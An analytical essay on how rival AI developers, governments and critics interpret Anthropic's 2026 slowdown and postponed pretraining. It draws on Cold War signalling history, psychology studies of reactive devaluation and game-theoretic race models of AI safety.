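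These discounts are sound if the rival had grounds for its doubts before it saw the concession. They become a bias when the rival decides that chips must have been short because it cannot believe the developer would have waited willingly. The rival can check for this bias by asking what it would have concluded if the developer had trained on schedule. Suppose it starts with 50% confidence in the developer, thinks the developer is equally likely to postpone or to train on schedule, and would drop to 30% if the developer trained on schedule. It must then rise to 70% if the developer postpones, because the two possible estimates must average to 50%. A rival that would have lost confidence if the developer had trained on schedule, but gains none when it postpones, has made a mistake whatever the developer's motives are.

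In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), Robert Jervis criticized writers who explained Cold War distrust psychologically while assuming, on little evidence, that the Soviet Union was content with the status quo and seemed aggressive only because it feared the West. If a rival really is hostile, an observer who dismisses its concessions has understood it correctly. Similarly, a psychological explanation of why competitors distrust Anthropic would not show that Anthropic deserves their trust.

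Distrust can lead to disaster even when it is reasonable. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, quotes a model of firms racing towards a disaster, in which trust is each firm's prior that the other is rational. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, the firms may stop immediately or race until disaster. With high trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever shrinks with the square of the odds that the other firm is rational, so odds ten times better make that chance roughly a hundred times smaller. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes that slowing AI will require ways for companies to share information about what they are doing.

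### Dulles and the Soviet troop cuts

John Foster Dulles, US secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, is the best-known example of an official who explained concessions away. In *The belief system and national images*, Holsti (1962) coded 3,584 assertions about the Soviet Union from 434 documents containing Dulles's public statements in those years. The assertions concerned the hostility and success of Soviet policy, the country's strength, and how good or bad it was in general. When Dulles described Soviet policy as less hostile, his general opinion of the country hardly changed, but he tended to describe it as weaker and less successful, with correlations above 0.7 across half-year periods.

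In May 1956 the Soviet Union announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million, after a cut of 640,000 the previous August. Dulles attributed the new cut largely to economic need, and told reporters he would rather have the soldiers standing guard than making atomic bombs. On that reasoning, the Soviet Union was dangerous whether it kept its troops or released them.

Holsti's correlations do not prove that Dulles was biased, since a weak government may well behave better because it has to. Public statements are also an imperfect guide to what a secretary of state believes. *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen 2021) used archives to study the same episode and found more ordinary reasons for doubt. American officials were unsure how large the Soviet army was, and therefore how much a cut would reduce it. They also suspected that Moscow was modernising its forces for nuclear war, as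 the United States had been doing. The suspicion of a trick had some basis, since Nikita Khrushchev had told the Danish prime minister in March that unilateral cuts would "loosen up NATO" by making the alliance harder to justify to Western voters. Bowen concludes that Khrushchev also sincerely wanted to reduce tension, and that he made the cuts despite opposition from the military and the Soviet elite.

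Ullrich's *American Perceptions of Destalinisation* finds that Dulles and President Eisenhower did revise their view of the Soviet Union, but only in 1956, three years after Stalin's death. Either a very low prior or bias could explain such slow learning.

Bowen compared nine Soviet attempts at reassurance and argues that American officials believed the ones in which a Soviet leader seemed to risk his own position at home. They took Khrushchev's large troop cut in 1960 as genuine because they could see that he was defying his generals, whereas they thought domestic weakness had forced him to make the 1956 cut. A leader can also take too much risk. American officials believed Mikhail Gorbachev's 1988 cuts were sincere, but they feared that hardliners might overthrow him and reverse the cuts. Bowen found only limited support for his theory in the 1956 case, where the officials' existing opinion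 of the Soviet Union also explains their reaction.

If the theory applies to companies, competitors would find restraint most convincing when a chief executive imposes it over the objections of investors or senior staff. Anthropic's shares rose on the day Amodei announced the postponement, so outsiders saw little sign that he had risked his position.

### The same proposal from different authors

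While Reagan and Gorbachev were in office, Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and their colleagues asked American pedestrians about a plan for deep nuclear cuts by both sides, varying only whose plan they said it was. When they attributed it to Reagan, 90% thought it favoured the United States or treated both sides evenly. The share was 80% when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts and 44% when they attributed it to Gorbachev. The researchers called this reactive devaluation. Most of the difference came from distrust of the adversary, since the share fell 36 points between the analysts and Gorbachev and only 10 between Reagan and the analysts.

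The same group studied Stanford students who wanted the university to sell its investments in companies operating in South Africa. The students compared a plan to sell some of the investments immediately with a plan to sell all of them later if conditions had not improved. Each plan seemed a smaller concession to students who heard that the university was about to adopt it. When neither plan was imminent, 69% thought immediate partial sales would be the bigger concession, compared with 85% when they heard that the university was about to adopt the later deadline and 40% when they heard that it was about to sell immediately.

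Part of this effect may be sound inference, although psychologists usually present it as a bias. A pedestrian cannot easily work out which country a missile treaty would favour, and Gorbachev was unlikely to propose one that he thought would hurt the Soviet Union. A university also tends to grant the concession it minds least. Discounting a proposal because of its source is harder to defend when the observer can judge the terms directly. A competing laboratory knows from its own work how the 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei proposes would affect its research, so his authorship should influence its opinion of the rule much less than it influences a legislator's. The 80% figure for the analysts' version also suggests that rules to slow AI would be judged more fairly if they did not come from the leading companies.

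### Hawks, doves and costly signals

In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) tested the theory that a large enough sacrifice will persuade even a hostile audience. They ran two survey experiments with members of the American public, using the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. Doves, who already favoured cooperation, updated their beliefs most, taking Iran's costly concessions as evidence of good intentions, while hawks tended to dismiss them. The concessions therefore widened the disagreement between the two groups.

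A low prior alone would not have this effect for long. In the invented example below, a dove starts with a 60% estimate that a developer is sincere, and two hawks start with 20%. Each signal is three times as likely to come from a sincere developer as from an insincere one. The dove and the first hawk accept this ratio, but the second hawk finds reasons to discount each signal and uses a ratio of 1.1 instead.

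| Signals seen | Dove | Hawk who accepts the evidence | Hawk who explains it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 82% | 43% | 22% |
| 2 | 93% | 69% | 23% |
| 3 | 98% | 87% | 25% |

After three signals, the first hawk trusts the developer almost as much as the dove does, while the gap between the second hawk and the dove has grown much wider. A developer facing the first hawk should keep making the same kind of sacrifice. More of these sacrifices would do little to persuade the second hawk, so a developer facing that hawk would do better to rule out the hawk's other explanation for them, for example by letting an outsider confirm that the developer was not short of chips.

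People also seem to believe threats more readily than concessions. *Quick on the Draw* reports a survey experiment in which Americans judged a foreign state hostile when it mobilised even a small part of its army, but did not judge it conciliatory even when it withdrew a large part. A government may be right to prepare for the worst, since mistaking an enemy for a friend can be disastrous, but that is not a reason to believe that a withdrawal means nothing.

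*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes a dispute that these findings bear on. Offensive realists think states must assume the worst about each other, so even two peaceful states end up competing. Their opponents reply that a peaceful state can always find a gesture that sacrifices enough to be believed but is safe enough to risk. Such a gesture may not exist for an audience like the second hawk.

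### What leaders and intelligence services notice

For *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Keren Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on British assessments of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and US assessments of the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan. She found that leaders relied on theories they already held and on information they found vivid, especially from their own meetings with the other side. Intelligence services concentrated on the adversary's weapons, which they were expert at counting. Neither group consistently gave costly actions the weight they should have under signalling theory.

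Judging a rival by personal impressions of its leader or by its weapons can mislead. Neville Chamberlain came away from his first meeting with Hitler in September 1938 believing that he could rely on Hitler's word. Counting weapons can lead to the opposite error, because a government that wants peace may still build them. Bowen quotes a memo of May 1979 in which Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, wrote that even benign Soviet intentions were becoming "increasingly suspect" because of what the Soviet Union could do.

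The following month in Vienna, Carter asked Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev to promise that his country would build no more than 30 Backfire bombers a year. Brezhnev interrupted his own foreign minister to agree. Bowen considers this important because Carter saw for himself that Brezhnev would override opposition at home. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December nonetheless ended any chance that the Senate would ratify their arms treaty.

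A foreign intelligence service watching Anthropic would probably count chips and data centres, which might look the same throughout the six-week postponement. A rival chief executive who knows Amodei would more likely rely on an opinion of him formed over years. Either could overlook a more revealing fact, such as which researchers Anthropic had moved to safety work.

### How Beijing responded to the slowdown calls

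Amodei published his first essay on pacing on Saturday 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it that weekend. By Monday, two Chinese ministries had responded. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* in The Straits Times. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wanted "technological hegemony", and noted that the ministry had treated a chief executive's personal essay as though it were White House policy.

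China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, went further in an editorial published the same day, calling the executives' proposals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It likened them to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". Editorials in state newspapers usually stay close to official policy, but they do not commit the government to anything.

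The harshest judgements came from commentators. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published on 16 September in Global Times, another state newspaper, quoted Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert. "No company will actually slow down," he said, because each wants the others to slow down while it keeps running. OpenAI had already paused some training in August, and Anthropic's postponement in November was further evidence against his prediction, though Ma could reply that Anthropic's research never stopped.

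Qi also reported that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had said a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge. The commentators concluded that Johnson's refusal to slow down and Amodei's call to do so were both meant to contain China. But if proposing a slowdown and rejecting one would indicate that motive equally, neither is evidence of it, and a case for suspicion needs other grounds.

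In his essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. He wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Under his plan, democratic countries would coordinate first and approach authoritarian ones afterwards. Stan reports that Xiang Ligang, one of three researchers Global Times had consulted for its first report, objected that Amodei accepted the need to cooperate with China while trying to slow it down.

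Anthropic had taken this position long before the summer's incidents. Tarun Chhabra (2025) testified for the company before a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. He added that Anthropic refused to serve majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. A paper by Anthropic on AI leadership in 2028 recommends tighter limits on Chinese laboratories' computing power so that democracies can lock in a commanding lead. Western readers noticed the pattern too. The technology news site The Decoder had described an essay Amodei wrote in June as "Cold War logic in AI clothing".

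Someone who sincerely feared both uncontrolled AI and a Chinese lead would ask for a slowdown and for chip controls, but so would someone who cared only about the American lead and found safety a convenient argument. Chinese officials therefore had good reason to infer little about Amodei's motives from the September essay. They should have learned more from the November postponement, because it put part of the American lead at risk and Anthropic did not wait for China to reciprocate.

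A rival can doubt Amodei's motives and still agree with him about the danger. On 14 September, the day of the ministries' responses, China released an updated AI safety framework that said AI was showing a tendency towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. This was the first of the two dangers that had persuaded Amodei to call for pacing. The framework, drafted under the country's internet regulator, also called for vigilance about whether the technology might develop beyond human control. In June, Premier Li Qiang had warned a business conference in Dalian of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology", according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. Even the China Daily editorial said the two countries should cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone.

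Chinese officials may also believe more of the warnings than they admit. Agreeing in public that AI was dangerously fast would strengthen the American case for denying China chips, and with talks with Washington coming up, they would not want to concede anything early. But their statements of concern could be just as tactical, since a government gives up very little by issuing a framework document. Bowen could compare what American officials said about Soviet concessions with what they wrote privately, but nobody outside the Chinese government can yet make the same comparison for Chinese officials in 2026.

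Chinese experts responded to the November essays at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, as saying that "development is paramount". Gao would restrict only systems that can exceed their original design limits or change their own objectives. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that Gong Ke, director of a research institute on AI strategy, said evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He also called for mandatory incident reporting. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated, warned that leading companies may not know in advance when a model will exceed the limits they have set for it.

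These men advise the government or run institutes, but they do not speak for the government. They still rejected a general slowdown after learning of Anthropic's postponement. But Gao's exception could cover some of the self-improving systems that worry Amodei, and Amodei himself has asked for incident reporting. They and Amodei disagreed partly about who should decide, and a larger sacrifice by Anthropic would not settle that.

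### When a warning looks like a trick

A developer that warns its rivals of a danger usually wants them to act, so the rivals have reason to suspect exaggeration. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* studies this problem with two competing laboratories. Each has a private system for detecting danger and decides whether to undertake an expensive safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

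The paper's first result is a "hysteresis trap." Hysteresis means that what happens now depends on past events as well as present conditions. The laboratories fear losing their place in the race, so they set too high a threshold of risk for taking action, and even compelling warnings then fail to trigger a joint response.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how such a trap can work. Each laboratory loses 5 by doing the safety project, and a laboratory that skips it loses 100 if there is a disaster. A laboratory that does the project alone loses a further 25 by falling behind, and its rival gains 5. If the rival is already doing the project, a laboratory should do it too once the risk exceeds 10%, because skipping it would avoid the loss of 5 and bring a gain of 5. If the rival is not doing it, the project is worthwhile only when the risk exceeds 30%. Suppose both are racing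 and learn from a warning that the risk is 20%. Neither starts the project, and each faces an expected loss of 20, although each would lose only 5 if they both did it. If both had already been doing the project when the same warning arrived, both would have continued.

The second result is that a laboratory can undermine trust in everything it shares if it selects evidence to make a danger look more severe. Suppose a test raises an alarm 60% of the time when a danger is real and 10% of the time when it is not. One honestly reported alarm has a likelihood ratio of 6 and would raise a rival's estimate of the probability of danger from 10% to 40%. But if the laboratory ran ten independent tests and reported only one that raised an alarm, it would have had a 65% chance of finding an alarm even without any danger. The ratio falls to about 1.5, and the rival's estimate should rise only to about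 15%. A rival that merely suspects such selection will discount an honest warning too.

According to the paper, a warning is most credible when rivals are close to being able to verify the evidence themselves. This is a problem for a leading developer, which may see a danger months before anyone else has a model that shows it. Amodei's September essay relied on two kinds of evidence. One was the attack on Hugging Face, which outsiders had investigated and the victim had disclosed before OpenAI admitted any part in it. The other was Anthropic's account of how much AI was speeding up its own research, which was much harder to check. Chinese developers that see the same speedup in their own laboratories will have less need to rely on Anthropic's account.

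Even a warning that everyone believes may not slow a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a contest in which the winner takes nearly everything, and finds that a limited disaster would do little unless it changed the payoffs, for example by leading governments to impose liability. It could speed up the race if each side rated its own prospects above its rival's. RogerDearnaley's argument against stopping alone, mentioned earlier, explains why. A developer that thinks AI is safer in its own hands than in anyone else's has more reason to get there first when the potential disaster is worse.

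### The charge of regulatory capture

American critics have their own version of Beijing's suspicion. They suspect that safety rules would protect the companies asking for them. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that established firms often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fearmongering and of harming start-ups. A month later Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that people seeking regulatory capture were using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence.

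If a law requires audits, testing and paperwork that cost $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.04% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $100 million spends 20%. A large company could therefore welcome the law without caring about safety.

Amodei replied to Sacks that Anthropic had supported a California law that exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. This answers the charge about small start-ups but not about middle-sized challengers. At the same $20 million cost, a company just over the threshold would spend 4% of its revenue, a hundred times the share that the largest company spends. Developers that give their models away may also have little revenue to pay for tests. Some rules would be hard for them to follow at any size, because they cannot withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

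The waiting period Amodei wants is less convenient for an incumbent. The company with the world's best model gains the most from using it to build the next one, so a wait of 60 to 90 days would hurt the leader most. Challengers could use the time to catch up, unless the law made them wait too. The power to block models would also give future governments, including ones hostile to Anthropic, leverage over its main business.

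The critics may still be right about motives. Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that laws closing shops that sold alcohol on Sundays had the support of Baptists, who disapproved of drinking, and of bootleggers, who sold it illegally when the shops were shut. An observer could not tell from a person's support for the law which group he belonged to. But the two groups would disagree about the details, since only the Baptists would want the police to go after bootleggers as well. While Congress drafts a law, competitors can similarly watch whether Anthropic more readily gives up the exemption for small companies or inspectors' access to its own laboratories.

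## How competing developers respond

A competitor can accept that Anthropic means well and still not slow down. It can match Anthropic's restraint, exploit it, or say it agrees and carry on as before. Its choice depends on how far behind it is, how much it expects to gain by winning, and whether careful work brings it staff, customers and friendlier regulators. A laboratory one month behind Anthropic could take the lead during a six-week delay, while one a year behind would still be far from catching up.

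### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

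A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When a rival succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which helps a lot when μ is 1 and very little when μ is 10.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same *s*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, at

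*s* = μ/(*en*)

or at complete safety if μ is at least *en*. With two teams and both μ and *e* at 1, each chooses a safety of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Each of the five is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by being reckless if it does.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model assumes a disaster hurts every firm equally. If a rival's disaster left the others unharmed, they would have less reason to race against a reckless competitor.

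### What teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues solve two more versions. In one, each team knows only its own capability *x* and chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risks.

If all teams know each other's capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead Δ over the second. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning this way would give it a payoff of about *s* − Δ, while letting the leader win would give it (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The runner-up therefore gains by overtaking if *s* is above Δ/*e*, so that is the highest safety the leader can keep without being overtaken. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the maximum is 0.2.

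The table applies their formulas to races in which μ is 3.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each knows its own | If each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 17% | 33% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 40% | 50% | 54% |

Knowledge, enmity and extra teams all make these races more dangerous, except where the risk is already zero. Some other races don't follow this pattern. If μ is 1 and enmity is 0.5, two teams that know each other's capabilities have a 42% chance of disaster, compared with 56% if each knows only its own. If μ is 10, enmity is 1 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because a weak and therefore reckless team is less likely to win.

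This seems to be a reason against publishing measures of progress, as OpenAI has begun to do with its perplexity scores. But the teams in this model choose their level of safety once, at the same time, and cannot see or respond to each other's choices.

### When one developer commits first

One extension of the model lets one team commit before the other chooses. In the two-team race where nobody knows any capability and both μ and *e* are 1, each team without a commitment chooses a safety of 0.5 and can expect a payoff of 0.25. Now suppose the first team promises complete safety and keeps the promise.

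| | Safety of first and second team | First team's payoff | Second team's payoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Second team believes the commitment | 1 and 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 12% |
| Second team does not believe it | 1 and 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 44% |

If the second team believes the promise, its best response is to raise its own safety to about 0.82. It doesn't need to take as many risks to win, and because it is the likely winner, its own recklessness would hurt it more. It matches only part of the first team's restraint and exploits the rest, so it still wins two races in three. Both teams end up better off. If the second team doesn't believe the promise, the first team gets half of what it would have got by racing.

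Real competitors also need time to exploit restraint. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the postponement does not affect the models Anthropic already sells. A rival that keeps to its own schedule will gain customers only when it releases its next model before Anthropic does, so December 2026 sales cannot show whether anyone has exploited the delay.

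### When companies want common rules

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of finishing first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, and the eventual AGI is more likely to be catastrophic.

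The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes research finding that if one company convincingly commits to a slower and safer course, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

Their most surprising result is that firms keep racing even when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for each firm. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well compete and hope to win.

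Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers with equal chances of winning are racing for a prize of 100, and that each would lose 100 in a catastrophe, which has a 60% probability. Each expects 8 from the prize, which can be won only if there is no catastrophe, and −60 from the risk, for a total of −52. If one developer dropped out and the other four continued, the risk might fall to 55%. The developer that left would then expect −55, so it stays in. A rule that slowed all five and reduced the risk to 10% would raise each developer's expected total to 8, so all of them would welcome it even though none would slow down alone.

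Bueno de Mesquita concludes that firms may support regulation because limits that apply to every firm relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. A firm could therefore call for regulation without being public-spirited or planning to shut out small competitors. For rivals, such calls are weak evidence of sincerity, since a developer that cared only about its own profits could make them too.

The number of firms also affects whether limiting their computing power would make AGI safer. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer when there are few competitors, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety, but it makes AGI more dangerous when there are many. A government that restricts chips in a market with few developers could therefore slow them down but also make them less careful.

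### Leaders and followers

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can change their development speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a constant rate between those extremes. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

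If the risk is low enough, both firms race. If it is high enough, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at full speed is not. In between, the firms may both race or both pace, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, as in the assurance game. Suppose that racing together would raise each firm's profits by 30% a year and that safety advances at half of full speed. Pacing together would then reduce each firm's growth by 15 percentage points a year, so both firms are better off pacing if the yearly risk of disaster beyond the safe level is above about 15%.

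In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader goes a certain distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until either the safe level rises to its position or its rival catches up. Once tied, the firms pause if they are only a little beyond the safe level and may race if they are far beyond it.

A leader may pause out of pure self-interest, and a follower may keep training even if it is committed to pacing. If Anthropic was ahead in November 2026, rivals can infer from its postponement that it thinks the danger is high, but they can infer less about whether it would give up profit for safety. A follower's intentions become clearer after it catches up and either slows down or keeps going.

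Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms hide their capabilities, because a firm can build a larger lead in secret before its rival reacts. The 2013 model gave the opposite result about information, but its teams make a single choice, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and respond. AI developers will probably keep reacting to each other for years, so the newer result is a better guide to whether they should publish their progress.

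### The exchange from September to December 2026

Amodei published his first essay on pacing at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), endorsed it within an hour. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, followed at 7 p.m., according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The table compares each company's statements with its conduct. The dates for Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon come from 9to5Mac, AFP and 9to5Google, and the account of Mark Zuckerberg's remarks comes from ETV Bharat.

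| Date | Statement | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Anthropic: Amodei calls for slower progress and commits to embedded evaluators | Released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, admitted METR in October, released new Fable and Mythos models on 9 November |
| 12 September | SpaceXAI: Musk writes "Dario is right" | Had released Grok 4.6 on 12 August |
| 12 September | OpenAI: Altman agrees on the need to pace, and soon promises to admit evaluators too | Had paused some training in August and begun releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, paused work on its most capable models later that month, dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, signed up four evaluators on 16 November |
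| 12 September | Google: Hassabis says the direction is correct but the details need work | Announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with restricted access at first |
| 15 September | Meta: Zuckerberg implies that an industry-wide slowdown is unnecessary | Had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns |
| 22 November | OpenAI: Jakub Pachocki proposes common limits on development | Published its pretraining scores |
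| 30 November | Anthropic: Amodei proposes legal speed limits | Postponed a pretraining run and adopted a 14-day wait |
| 30 November | OpenAI: Altman and Greg Brockman call for shared standards | Announced no new delay |

Model releases are poor evidence of whether a developer has slowed down. Google kept releasing models after saying it agreed with the call for a slowdown, but Anthropic also released one ten days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made that call. Amodei had written that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and developers had probably done most of the work on September's models before his essay appeared. The starting dates of new training runs and the internal use of new models would be better evidence. Anthropic has announced changes to both, while Musk and Hassabis endorsed the call without making any commitment.

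Zuckerberg saw no need for a general slowdown, but Meta had held back a model because of its own concerns. A rival that relied only on his statements would have underestimated Meta's caution.

OpenAI's emphasis changed. In September, Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). By 30 November, OpenAI was complaining that it had to make safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs" followed comparable standards. These positions are compatible, since a company can admit evaluators on its own and still want competitors to share the burden of a long pause.

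The November statement came hours after Amodei's, but it did not mention Anthropic, copy the 14-day wait or postpone a training run. It also said OpenAI wanted many companies to succeed rather than a single winner. In the 2013 model, a race is safer when teams care less about losing, but usually more dangerous when there are more teams, so OpenAI's wish could make the race either safer or more dangerous.

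On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that competitors accept a limit based on a measure OpenAI had chosen. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, observes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word. Each token is then easier to predict, so a simple per-token comparison would put Anthropic closer to any limit than OpenAI. Suppose two equally good models have a log-perplexity of 1 per word. The one that uses 1.3 tokens per word scores about 0.77 per token, and the one that uses 1.6 scores about 0.63. A limit of 0.70 would stop only the second. Measuring per character would remove this bias, and Pachocki said developers could find ways to make the scores comparable.

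Altman publicly backed the proposal, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. But The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) described no other developer as agreeing to it. OpenAI was not slowing its own pretraining progress at the time, at least by the proposed metric. It acknowledged a steep acceleration in its scores during 2026, which it attributed mostly to earlier investments in research and computing.

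### Matching, coincidence or a common cause

When two developers slow down around the same time, one may be following the other, or both may be reacting to the same events. Many such events occurred in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. That month, a public letter asked the US government to support an international effort to make pacing possible. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed it, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Hugging Face was then attacked, other incidents were disclosed, and an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that AI threatened humanity.

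The order of events also makes it hard to say who led whom. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it had already paused some reinforcement learning in August, before Amodei's first essay. Its broader pause in September came more than two months before he announced the postponement. Berkowitz reported that Altman had told Fortune the day before the essay that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also already discussing a body to test advanced models. According to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, CNN traced those talks to an essay Hassabis wrote in July.

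An observer can learn more from how closely a rival copies a measure than from whether it slows down at all. Suppose the observer thinks a rival is equally likely to be following Anthropic or acting independently. After a summer of incidents, perhaps 90% of followers and 60% of independent developers would pause some training, so a pause would raise the probability that the rival is following from 50% to only 60%. If 30% of followers but only 2% of independent developers would adopt a 14-day wait before using new models in research, adopting one would raise that probability from 50% to 94%.

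By that test, Altman's promise to admit embedded evaluators is the clearest case of matching. He referred to Amodei's idea and promised the same thing within days. The agreements OpenAI signed two months later are more ambiguous, because in the meantime it had backed a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would make such evaluators compulsory, and the White House Accord had encouraged similar steps across the industry. OpenAI may have been keeping its promise to match Anthropic, preparing for a law, or both.

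The timing of OpenAI's 30 November statement suggests a reply to Amodei's essay, but its main proposal, limits that developers would cross only after showing adequate safeguards, had appeared in Pachocki's post eight days earlier. OpenAI could also have known about the postponed training run from Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October. The essay may have determined when OpenAI published, but there is little sign that it changed what OpenAI was willing to do.

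January should provide a better test of why competitors slowed down. A competitor that slowed down to match Anthropic would have a reason to speed up when Anthropic resumes pretraining. One that slowed down because of its own incidents would wait until it had fixed the problems, whatever Anthropic did. A competitor could make its reason clear sooner by saying in advance which of Anthropic's actions would lead it to resume.

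No public evidence shows how OpenAI, Google, Meta or SpaceXAI privately interpreted Anthropic's commitments. Their executives' posts show what they wanted others to hear. Minutes, internal messages or testimony might show whether any of them changed a training schedule because of Anthropic, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI could make some of that material public. Until then, claims that competitors saw the postponement as weakness, or as an example to follow, are guesses.

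### Testing the race to the top

The Race to the Top, Amodei's idea that competition can spread responsible practices, predicts more matching among rivals than the race models do. Amodei says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect to recruitment, and that the mechanism also works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. He considers these effects very strong and thinks people underestimate them because they are decentralised and often implicit, but he gives no figures.

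The 2013 model can include this idea. Suppose complete safety brings a team a reward *b* in staff, customers and goodwill, whether or not it wins, and partial safety brings a proportionate share. When nobody knows any capability, each team now chooses

*s* = μ(1/*n* + *b*)/*e*

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and both μ and *e* at 1, a reward of 0.25 raises safety from 0.5 to 0.75 and halves the chance of disaster to 25%. But *b* is a share of the prize for winning. If the prize becomes ten times as large and recruits are worth the same as before, *b* falls to 0.025 and safety to 0.525. Competition for staff may therefore restrain developers while the prize is next year's sales, and do very little once they think the winner will automate AI research.

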